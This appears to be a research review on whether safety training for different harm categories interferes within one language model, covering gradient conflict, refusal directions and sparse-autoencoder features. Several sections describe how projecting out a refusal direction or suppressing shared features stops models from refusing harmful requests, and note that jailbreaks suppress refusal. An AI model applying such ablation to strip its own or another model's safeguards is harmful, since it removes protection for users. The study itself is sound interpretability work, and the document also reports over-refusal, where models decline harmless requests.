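# Do safety objectives for different kinds of harm interfere within one trained model?

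## What would it mean for one safety goal to interfere with another?

Companies that offer a large language model, a program that answers written requests with text, train it to refuse some requests. A harm category is one kind of harm in a safety policy, such as fraud, self-harm or malware. *AILuminate*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, privacy, defamation and hate. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of moderation systems, has 11. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is much finer, with 46 written policies (17 of them describing harmless material) and 2,940 subcategories.

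A single model usually has to handle every kind of harm, so teaching it to refuse help with one, such as malware, could make it worse at refusing help with another, such as fraud.

Even one category of harm is hard to get right, because harmless requests can look much like harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by as few words as possible. The harmless requests below come from that paper.

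| Harm category | Harmful request | Harmless near-twin |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | How to kill a person | How to kill a Python process (stop a running computer program) |
| Illegal drugs | Where to buy coke, meaning cocaine | Where to buy a can of coke |
| Privacy | The home address of a private individual | The address of the White House |

Refusing the harmless twin is called over-refusal. A model's decision boundary separates the inputs it refuses or flags from those it lets through. The table gives some idea of why one boundary might not serve every category. The answer depends on the target for violence, on the sense of a word for drugs, and on whose address it is for privacy. Sometimes vocabulary doesn't help to tell the twins apart. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes pairs that name the same event, where one prompt asks the model to explain it and the other asks the model to advocate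 for it.

Developers enforce these boundaries in two main ways. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline, by example or by reward. In training by example, developers mix ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts answered by refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), making about 5% of the mixture refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. In training by reward, the model produces answers and a grader scores them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt has a category, and every category has its own written specification, so one set of parameters is trained on many specifications. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful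 it is. OpenAI presents this method as a replacement for rewarding flat refusals.

The other way is a guard model, a separate classifier that flags harmful prompts before the main model sees them, or harmful responses before the user does. The worry about interference is most explicit for guard models. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that different harms need different decision boundaries, and that combining them in one guard makes those boundaries less distinct. Their example is a software agent that deletes a user's emails without permission, which breaks the rules for agents but may fit no conventional category of harmful content. Testing their claim requires a comparison of one general guard with several specialised ones, and a more exact definition of interference.

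### Loss, gradient and the first-order rule

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model is doing. For a refusal example, the loss is high when the model gives the desired refusal a low probability. Let L₁ be the average loss on fraud examples and L₂ the average loss on self-harm examples. Both depend on the same parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. If L₁ depended only on one half of the parameters and L₂ only on the other half, adjusting the model to lower one loss could not affect the other, so the two goals could not interfere.

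The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. Training steps against it. With two categories trained together, the step is −η(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients and η is a small number, the step size. For a small enough step, the change in the first loss is approximately

ΔL₁ ≈ −η g₁·(g₁ + g₂) = −η(|g₁|² + g₁·g₂).

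The dot in g₁·g₂ means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The |g₁|² part always lowers L₁. The g₁·g₂ part is the other category's effect, which can lower or raise L₁. When g₁·g₂ is negative, the two objectives are in gradient conflict, meaning that a small step for one alone would raise the other's loss.

In a toy model with two parameters, let g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−1.8, 2.4) and η = 0.1. The sum of the gradients is (−0.8, 2.4). Its dot product with g₁ is −0.8, so L₁, the fraud loss, rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Its dot product with g₂ is 1.44 + 5.76 = 7.2, so L₂ falls by 0.72. The total loss, which training optimises, falls by 0.64, so anyone watching only the total would miss that the model had got worse on fraud.

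The first loss rose because g₂ both conflicted with g₁ and was much longer. If g₂ keeps its direction but shrinks from length 3 to length 1, it becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product is still negative, at −0.6, but both losses now fall by 0.04. The first loss rises only if the dot product is negative and its absolute value exceeds |g₁|², which generally requires g₂ to be a good deal longer than g₁. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) also argue that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, the paper that made gradient conflict a standard topic. They expect damage when conflict coincides with a large difference in length and with high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. Their method projects the conflicting component out of each gradient before combining them.

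Curvature matters because the rule above is only an approximation. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) gives the full change in an earlier goal's loss after later training has moved the parameters by δ. The change has two parts: the dot product of the earlier goal's gradient with δ, and half the squared length of δ times the average curvature in that direction. If the model had finished learning the earlier goal, that goal's gradient is close to zero, and so is the first part, whichever way δ points. The curvature part can still be large, so a small move in a direction of high curvature can do damage that the dot product would not predict.

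### Gradients, representations and behaviour

A researcher can look for interference at three levels: in the gradients during training, in the model's internal representations (the patterns of activity by which it encodes an input), and in what the model refuses or flags after training. Studies have found little evidence that a finding at one level settles the question at the next, though most of these studies come from outside safety research.

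A gradient is computed at one point in training, on one batch of examples. Thousands of steps follow, and a conflict at one step may be gone a hundred steps later. Even persistent conflict need not hurt the finished model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, trained image classifiers on a target task together with auxiliary ones and found no strong correlation between gradient conflict and performance on held-out images. They suggest that a conflicting task may act like weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters that often conflicts with the main objective but still improves the result by keeping the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, studied both image and language tasks and found that more conflict went with worse optimisation during training but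 had little or no correlation with performance on new examples.

Tasks can also interfere when their gradients show little overall conflict. Ding and colleagues trained a language model with four billion parameters by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.49 after the mathematics stage but 57.66 at the end. Yet when they trained on all four domains at once, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients (the dot product divided by both lengths) stayed near zero throughout. These results come from different runs, so the comparison is imperfect, but the joint run also produced a lower mathematics score than training on mathematics alone. Part of the explanation is that a dot product over the whole model is a sum over its components, so steady conflict in some components was offset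 by steady agreement in others.

It is just as easy to read too much into representations, which sit between gradients and behaviour. In the same study, the neurons that training changed most were largely different from one domain to another, with an overlap below 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The neurons most active on mathematics and on question answering, however, overlapped at 0.515. Training for two goals can therefore change mostly different neurons even when both goals use many of the same ones. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared sentiment classification, translation and question answering in four models. The layers that changed most in training were mostly not the ones containing the components that drove performance. When different kinds of task relied on the same components,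 training on one did not improve the other and sometimes made it worse. So even if fraud and self-harm turned out to rely on the same components, we still wouldn't know whether training on one helps the other, hurts it or has no effect.

### The test for negative transfer

That leaves behaviour, which can be tested by training one model on a single category of harm and another on that category together with the rest, then subtracting the first model's held-out performance on the category from the second's. Jiang and colleagues call this difference the transfer gain. A positive gain, or positive transfer, means that training on the other categories helped, and a negative gain, or negative transfer, means that it hurt.

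The comparison is fair only if both models have the same size, the same examples of the category in question and the same compute. Compute is the hardest to match fairly, because if both runs take the same number of steps and the joint run divides every batch among ten categories, it trains on a tenth as many fraud examples. Apparent interference may then be undertraining. Mueller and colleagues held the number of steps equal and summed the task losses, so adding tasks did not reduce any task's weight. Another option is to pad the single-category run with harmless text. The held-out set should also include harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful prompts.

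In joint training, a developer chooses how much weight each loss gets, and a poor choice can by itself cause negative transfer. Jiang and colleagues call negative transfer weak when it appears at a given weighting, and strong when no weighting avoids it. Only strong negative transfer is good evidence that two goals are hard to combine.

*Improving General Text Embedding Model* (2024) reports such a comparison for models that turn text into vectors for search and similarity. The jointly trained model did worse than task-specific models on 13 of 16 Chinese tasks and 12 of 25 English ones. The Chinese results look like serious interference, but the English results are close to an even split, so one run on one dataset is a poor basis for a general rule.

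Other things can also look like interference between harms, most commonly unequal data. When one category has far more examples than another, its gradients dominate the updates and the model learns the smaller category slowly. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that self-harm examples are sparse in public data. A guard that does badly on self-harm may just have seen too few examples of it.

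Safety goals can also interfere through inconsistent labels, which are harder to spot. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares 17 safety taxonomies. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, defines its self-harm category by responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, whereas OpenAI's moderation system also has a label for a speaker who expresses an intention to hurt themselves. Datasets also differ in what they label. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), the annotators of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, judged question and answer together, so a harmful question followed by a refusal can count as safe. Many other datasets treat the question itself as unsafe. Merging such sources trains the model on contradictory labels. When Mo and colleagues merged nine datasets and had three language models relabel them, the models disagreed on 12,327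 of 32,460 samples, or 38%. (Agreement required the same verdict and the same categories, so this overstates the disagreement about what is safe.) Mueller and colleagues show that bad labels for one task can hurt performance on another. They split a set of clothing images in half and trained on both halves as separate tasks, which improved performance. When they scrambled the labels of one half, performance on the other half got worse, even though both halves showed the same kinds of clothes.

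Tasks may also interfere because the model is too small. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a linear network with one shared layer, every task can reach its own best training loss at the same time if the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks. If it is narrower, the tasks compete for capacity. Size does not explain every case, since *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) found that negative transfer persisted in a wider network. Adding capacity can also remove the benefits of sharing. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) shows, again for a linear model, that tasks stop helping each other when the shared capacity is large enough. It therefore makes sense to repeat a test for interference at several model sizes.

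Lastly, almost any further training can damage a model overall, and this damage can be mistaken for interference between safety goals. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small open models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice or yes/no questions replied with a single character, and the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. If training on malware refusals seemed to weaken protection against hate speech, one would want to read the replies and run a control with the same amount of training on something unrelated to safety before concluding that the two goals interfere.

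### Harm against harm, and safety against helpfulness

Much of the research on "safety" and "gradient conflict" studies the conflict between refusing harmful requests and being useful, rather than conflict between safety goals. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, ordinary safety training. Its average safety score rose from 67.2 to 90.6, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.4 to 20.8. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) expresses the same trade-off as a single weight between a loss on harmful prompts and a loss on harmless ones. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *NeuronGuard* (2026) remove conflict between a safety gradient and the gradient of the task a customer wants the model to learn.

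All of these studies treat safety as a single objective to be balanced against helpfulness. If the objectives for fraud and self-harm conflicted, the conflict would be within the safety gradient, where none of these methods would measure it. It may also differ in strength from the conflict between safety and helpfulness. Refusing and helping require opposite outputs, but two harm categories mostly require the same output, a refusal, which is some reason to expect their gradients to agree on plainly harmful prompts. Conflict between harms seems more likely on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, or where the specifications require different replies. For example, a person in distress needs support, while someone asking for a weapon design needs a plain refusal.

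The symptom helps to distinguish interference between harm categories from a loss of helpfulness. If a developer adds malware to the safety training mix and the model starts to comply with fraud requests, one harm category has weakened another. If it starts to refuse ordinary programming questions, safety training has reduced helpfulness. A harder case is a model that, after the malware training, declines to give the address of the White House. The user sees over-refusal, but this counts as interference between harms because the training changed what the model treats as a privacy violation. A test that scores only harmful prompts would miss it.

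## Does a model store one notion of harm or many?

If a model used one internal signal for every kind of harm, training it to refuse malware requests would change the signal it also uses for fraud, so protection against the two would tend to rise and fall together. If each kind of harm had its own signal, training on malware could leave protection against fraud unchanged. Researchers look for such signals in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. In 2024 the evidence seemed to support a single signal. Later experiments suggest that the signal has a large shared part and smaller parts specific to particular harms, though most of these experiments used open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

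### The single refusal direction

An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction in that space that has something to do with refusal, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = m(harmful) − m(harmless).

This difference of means may reflect only the vocabulary of the two sets, so the researcher then tests v by changing the model's activations. One test adds v while the model processes a harmless request, to see whether the model starts refusing. The other projects v out, which means removing the part of each activation that lies along v, to see whether the model stops refusing harmful requests. If v points along the first of two axes, projecting it out turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). A direction is called a refusal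 direction if adding it raises refusal or removing it lowers refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model was enough to produce both effects. Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga when they added the direction, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer after the direction was projected out, while their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

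The method used by Arditi and colleagues would produce a single direction whether a model had one notion of harm or several, so their result doesn't show that these models have only one. They pooled harmful prompts from four datasets, so their direction averages over whatever categories those datasets contain. If each category's direction is measured against the same harmless prompts, and each category has the same number of prompts, the pooled direction is exactly the average of the category directions, however much they differ. They also kept only the best candidate direction for each model and did not look for a second. They describe their paper as an existence proof and warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

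Models seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. When they steered models by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations, the models treated harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models treated the instructions as harmful. A model may even represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) uses fine-tuning to tie the two directions together, because jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, work by suppressing them. The separation matters for interference between harm categories because a model could detect fraud and self-harm through different mechanisms and still refuse both through the same one.

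There is also more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each cone consists of a set of perpendicular directions and all their combinations with non-negative weights, and every such combination affects refusal. The search used a mixed set of harmful prompts and did not test whether any direction belonged to a particular category, so five dimensions do not imply five kinds of harm.

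### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They used 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones for each direction. Four kinds came from SorryBench, a refusal benchmark: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two more were general collections of unsafe prompts, and one consisted of harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake. The other four were unrelated to safety and covered requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person.

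In Gemma, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. This is a fair conclusion for the 11 kinds they studied, but the low values mostly involve refusals unrelated to safety. The directions for harm categories were much closer together, as in the values from SorryBench. The last column gives a non-safety kind for comparison.

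| Cosine in Gemma-2-9B | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Crime | | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Professional advice | | | | 0.47 |

Two random samples of crime prompts gave directions with a cosine of about 0.99, so the cosine of 0.92 between the hate speech and crime directions probably reflects a small but real difference. The true difference may be larger, because all these directions used harmless prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix. If SorryBench prompts differ from WildGuardMix prompts in length or style, that difference is part of all four SorryBench directions and makes them look more alike.

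Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At high strength, the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. With every direction, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob that makes the model refuse more requests of every kind when turned up.

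The directions' near-identical behaviour at high strength is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it sounds, because a model that refuses everything has the same refusal and over-refusal rates whatever caused the refusals. Joad and colleagues themselves describe the similarity as a high-strength limit. At less than a third of that strength, the directions had different effects. Gemma refused between 91% and 99% of harmful prompts with any of them, but its refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% for three of the non-safety directions to 82% for professional advice. The harm categories proper differed little, at 66% for crime, 65% for hate speech and 60% for inappropriate topics. Some of that small difference may arise because one direction acts more strongly than another at the same setting.

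Projecting directions out gives better evidence that harm categories share something. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction from Gemma and tested it on prompts it had previously refused. Gemma no longer refused any prompts about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories. After the same removal, Llama and Qwen refused at most 11% of the prompts in the three harm categories. One direction therefore matters for refusing all three harms, and something else helps produce non-safety refusals such as "I can't see the attachment".

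The directions differed more visibly in how the model worded its refusals. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it cited being an AI in every refusal. Along the crime direction, it cited harm, ethics or the law in 88% of refusals. Most directions from harm categories also led to refusals that cited harm, ethics or the law, so the wording again differs mainly between safety and everything else. Topic probably doesn't explain this difference, because each of the 11 prompt sets covered many subjects, and all of them included politics and law.

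Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied this difference in wording more closely in Gemma-2-9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.252). When they added the harmful-content direction to questions about the system prompt, the model still refused, but in different words. Terms such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), while random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. Most tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per condition, and protecting a system prompt is not a harm category in the sense used here.

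### Features common to every category

A direction is a coarse measure because it combines everything that differs between two sets of prompts. Sparse autoencoders give more detail. Each is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. These items, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as requests for criminal instructions.

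Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 features for each of their 11 kinds of refusal, by how much more often each feature was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. They kept the top 1,000 for each kind. In each of three layers of Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, while two random lists of that length would share about 61. Joad and colleagues describe the result as a reusable core of refusal features plus a long tail of specialised ones, such as features for harassment or for help with crimes.

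The size of the core is uncertain. According to Khindkar and Povarova, only about 91 features are active at a time in the dictionary for the middle of those three layers, so a list of 1,000 may contain many features with little connection to refusal. Nearly all the lists also shared the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that is unusually inactive on those prompts would rank high in all the lists that used them.

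Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a much shorter list and tested what the features do. They took seven harm categories that their two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, reliably refused. For each category they selected the 20 features with the largest estimated effect on refusal. All seven categories shared seven of their 20 features in Gemma and ten in Llama. Suppressing the shared features weakened refusal in every category, and did so more effectively than suppressing the remaining features from the category being tested. In Llama, suppressing only the remaining features had little effect.

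Those remaining features still influenced the common ones. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed them, the activity of the common features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. Features for drugs or violence respond to words in the request and activate shared features that lead to the refusal.

The split between common and specific features is less clean than the detector picture implies. Yeo and colleagues called a feature specific if even one of the seven categories lacked it, so a "specific" feature might be shared by the other six. They also began with features that lie close to a single refusal direction, which favours features common to all refusals. One feature can also respond to very different requests. Joad and colleagues asked a language model to label features from the prompts that activated them most. From crime prompts, it labelled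 one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" (doxxing is publishing someone's private details), which already spans two harm categories. From requests beyond the model's abilities, it gave the same feature a label about transcribing and translating attached media.

Suppressing selected features can affect one kind of refusal and leave another alone, at least when the two kinds are very different. When Khindkar and Povarova suppressed the features most associated with harmful content, Gemma's refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, but it still refused every question about its system prompt. When they suppressed the features for system-prompt questions, refusals of those questions fell to 35%, but Gemma still refused 95% of harmful requests. Most of the refusals lost in the second case became evasive answers that disclosed nothing. The separation was weaker in a late layer, where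 suppressing the harmful-content features affected both kinds of refusal.

### What is left after removing general harm

If the directions for hate speech and crime are mostly the same, the remaining difference could reflect only subject matter or carry some information about harm. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) isolated this difference and tested it in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

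They used 11 risk categories, each with 100 pairs of prompts that match in form and differ in intent. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, or to grow heirloom tomatoes. Each category's own harmless prompts serve as its baseline, which avoids the shared-baseline problem in Joad and colleagues' comparison. The difference of means over a category's pairs gives a category harm vector v_c. A further set of 100 pairs, mixed across all the categories, gives a general harm vector v_g. The category residual is what remains of v_c after projecting out the general vector:

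r_c = v_c − (v_c · u) u, where u = v_g / |v_g|.

In two dimensions, if v_g points along the first axis and v_c is (3, 1), removing the part of v_c that lies along v_g leaves a residual of (0, 1), which is perpendicular to general harm. If the residual held only subject matter, adding it to a harmless request might make the model treat the request as about hate or privacy, but not as harmful.

Park and colleagues added each residual to harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate, harassment and violence (one category in their scheme) and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, including malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with rank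 correlations (where 1 means identical order) of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen.

Refusal was less consistent. When Park and colleagues added the residuals and counted new refusals of harmless requests, the same three correlations were 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of harmless instructions that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points but led it to refuse only 1.0% of them. The illegal-activity residual raised perceived harm by only 5.1 points but led the model to refuse 7.1%. The harm and refusal percentages are not on the same scale, because the refusal test added the residual at more positions in the prompt. Still, if one quantity determined both judgements, it would be hard to explain why the hate residual had the larger effect on perceived harm but the smaller effect on refusal.

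The cross-model pattern may arise because models learn similar distinctions between harms from similar text, while the link from a given harm to a refusal depends more on each developer's safety training. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. With 11 categories, a few changes in rank can shift a correlation substantially, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.80 means less than the gap between 0.97 and 0.59.

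### What a shared core predicts for training

A simple model shows what these results would imply for training. Suppose that a single weighted sum, w · x, determines how strongly a model leans towards refusing, where x is the activation for a prompt measured relative to an average harmless prompt. A small training step that makes the model refuse a crime prompt x₁ more strongly adds a multiple of x₁ to the weights w. For another prompt x₂, the refusal score then changes in proportion to

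x₁ · x₂ = |s|² + t₁ · t₂.

Here s is the part common to both prompts, and t₁ and t₂ are their category-specific parts, each perpendicular to s.

If x₁ and x₂ are equally long, the increase in the second prompt's score equals the increase in the first's multiplied by the cosine between x₁ and x₂. As a rough guide, Joad and colleagues' values suggest that a training step on crime would help with hate speech 92% as much as it helps with crime, and with inappropriate topics 81% as much. The shared part always contributes positive transfer, so training on one harm could weaken refusal of another only if t₁ and t₂ pointed in strongly opposed directions. There is no sign of that in the cosines between SorryBench's categories.

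A harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, however, may lack the shared part s and still have some of the category-specific features. For example, the earlier question about how to kill a Python process resembles a violent request, but it is about programming, so it is closer to malware requests. If refusal training on malware puts more weight on programming features, t₁ · t₂ is positive, and the model becomes more likely to refuse the question. Training the model to answer it would push the weights in the opposite direction. This account therefore predicts that harm categories conflict mainly when the specific features of one also appear in harmless requests that resemble another, and that the conflict causes over-refusal.

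If every category depends on the same few features to turn a detected harm into a refusal, further training that weakens those features for one category would weaken refusal in all of them. Damage to one category's own detectors should affect the others less. Park and colleagues' results suggest that categories may also differ in how vulnerable they are to a weaker general signal. Hate and adult content have strong residuals, so they might keep some protection, whereas fraud and malware seem to rely more on the general signal. None of these studies trained a model to test these predictions.

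### Why geometry cannot settle the question

In a real network, later layers transform whatever earlier layers produce, so the simple model is wrong to treat activations as fixed and perpendicular parts as independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, yet projecting out either one weakened the other in later layers. They proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met that standard, and removing more of them together weakened refusal further, so some separate mechanisms do exist, though the angle between two directions was not enough to identify them.

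Park and colleagues found the same problem with their residuals. A residual has no component along general harm at the layer where they added it, but most residuals increased the activations' alignment with general harm in later layers more than random perpendicular directions did. Two categories whose specific parts look unrelated in one layer may therefore affect each other a few layers later.

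Nearly parallel directions can also behave differently. The hate-speech and crime directions in Gemma have a cosine of 0.92, but Joad and colleagues found that projecting out the hate-speech direction stopped only 0.4% of the model's refusals on a mixed set of prompts, while projecting out the crime direction stopped 14.1%. In Qwen, the figures were 6.5% and 48.3%. A small difference in angle can evidently have a large effect, so it is risky to read a cosine of 0.92 as 92% transfer.

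Training can also change the geometry. Khindkar and Povarova describe work by Alagharu and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a model to mark each refusal with a token for its category and obtained separable directions for the categories. Some of the shared core may predate refusal training, though, since Kissane and colleagues (2024, cited by Joad and colleagues) showed that models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests before any such training. A high cosine between the fraud and self-harm directions in a finished model could therefore mean that the two harms are naturally alike, or only that its developers trained it to answer both with the same refusal.

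## Do gradients from different harm categories conflict during refusal training?

No one seems to have published a table of cosine similarities between the gradients for different harm categories, such as fraud and self-harm, as a model learns to refuse them all. The nearest measurements pool all harms, compare the gradient from one refusal with that from a mixed batch, or compare gradients from safety training with those from ordinary tasks. These measurements suggest that gradients for different harms mostly agree when the refusals use similar wording, but they don't show whether particular pairs of categories conflict.

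### How concentrated refusal gradients are

The closest look at refusal gradients comes from Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, who wanted to know why models refuse harmless prompts. They took 200 harmful prompts with refusals, computed a separate gradient for each example in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, and stacked the gradients as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the gradients have the most energy. Energy here means squared length, added up over all the examples. The measure of concentration is the share of energy in the first k directions:

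C(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²),

where σⱼ² is the energy along the jth direction and r is the number of directions with any energy at all. If the 200 gradients were equally long and all perpendicular to each other, the first ten directions would hold 10/200 of the energy, or 5%. For the harmful prompts, they held 78%.

Refusals are repetitive, which alone could make the gradients similar. To test this, Chen and colleagues paired 200 harmless prompts with the same 200 refusals in random order, then paired those prompts with helpful answers.

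| Prompts and replies | Energy in the top ten directions | After subtracting the group's mean gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Harmless prompts, refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmless prompts, helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Switching the harmless prompts from helpful answers to refusals nearly doubled the concentration, from 0.29 to 0.57, so the refusal text accounts for much of it. Harmful prompts with the same set of refusals reached 0.78, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts contribute too. All the gradients in a group might also share one large component, such as a push towards opening with an apology. The last column shows the concentration after removing that component by subtracting the group's mean gradient from every example. The concentration fell in all three groups, but their order stayed the same.

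The comparison between harmful and harmless prompts is slightly uneven, because each harmful prompt kept the refusal written for it, while each harmless prompt got a refusal written for some other request. A question about cooking, for example, might be paired with a refusal to explain hacking. These mismatches may make the gradients more varied, which would explain some of the gap between 0.57 and 0.78. Shuffling the refusals among the harmful prompts as well would show how much of the gap they explain.

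### Concentrated gradients can still disagree

Gradients can concentrate their energy in one direction and still conflict, because energy is a sum of squares and squaring removes the sign. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an energy of 18 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so the first direction holds 90% of the energy, and their cosine is 0.8. Reversing the second gradient gives (−3, 1), which leaves the concentration at 90% but changes the cosine to −0.8. If (3, 1) and (−3, 1) were the gradients for fraud and self-harm, they would conflict strongly.

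The mean gradient is more useful here because it holds 90% of the energy in the first pair and only 10% in the second. For gradients of equal length, the mean's share of the energy equals the average cosine over all pairs (including each gradient paired with itself). Chen and colleagues do not report this share, but their figures imply a minimum. For harmful prompts, 22% of the energy lay outside the top ten directions before they subtracted the mean, and 41% of the remaining energy did afterwards. Subtracting the mean cannot increase the amount left outside, so the remaining energy was at most 0.22/0.41, or 54%, of the original, and the mean held at least 46%. If the gradients had similar lengths, the average cosine between gradients for refusals of harmful prompts was about 0.46 or more. The same calculation gives a minimum share of 37% for harmless prompts with refusals and 7% for harmless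 prompts with helpful answers.

This is fairly strong evidence against widespread conflict among refusal gradients in this model, but a minority could still conflict with the rest. If all 200 gradients were equally long and lay along a single line, 32 of them could point the opposite way and the average cosine would still be 0.46. Those 32 could include every gradient from one harm category, and Chen and colleagues did not break their results down by category.

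The same loss of sign affects the only published comparison that involves a batch with known harm categories. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, compared the gradient of a single refusal with the average gradient over 256 refusals from 11 categories. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94 in four models, on a scale where 1 means that the two gradients occupy the same subspace. Reversing one of the gradients would not change this number. The single refusals were also general ones, such as a refusal to help bypass security checks, so the comparison did not set one category against another. (Zhang and colleagues report an energy ratio as well, but they computed it within the gradient of one example, so their values are not comparable with those in the table above.)

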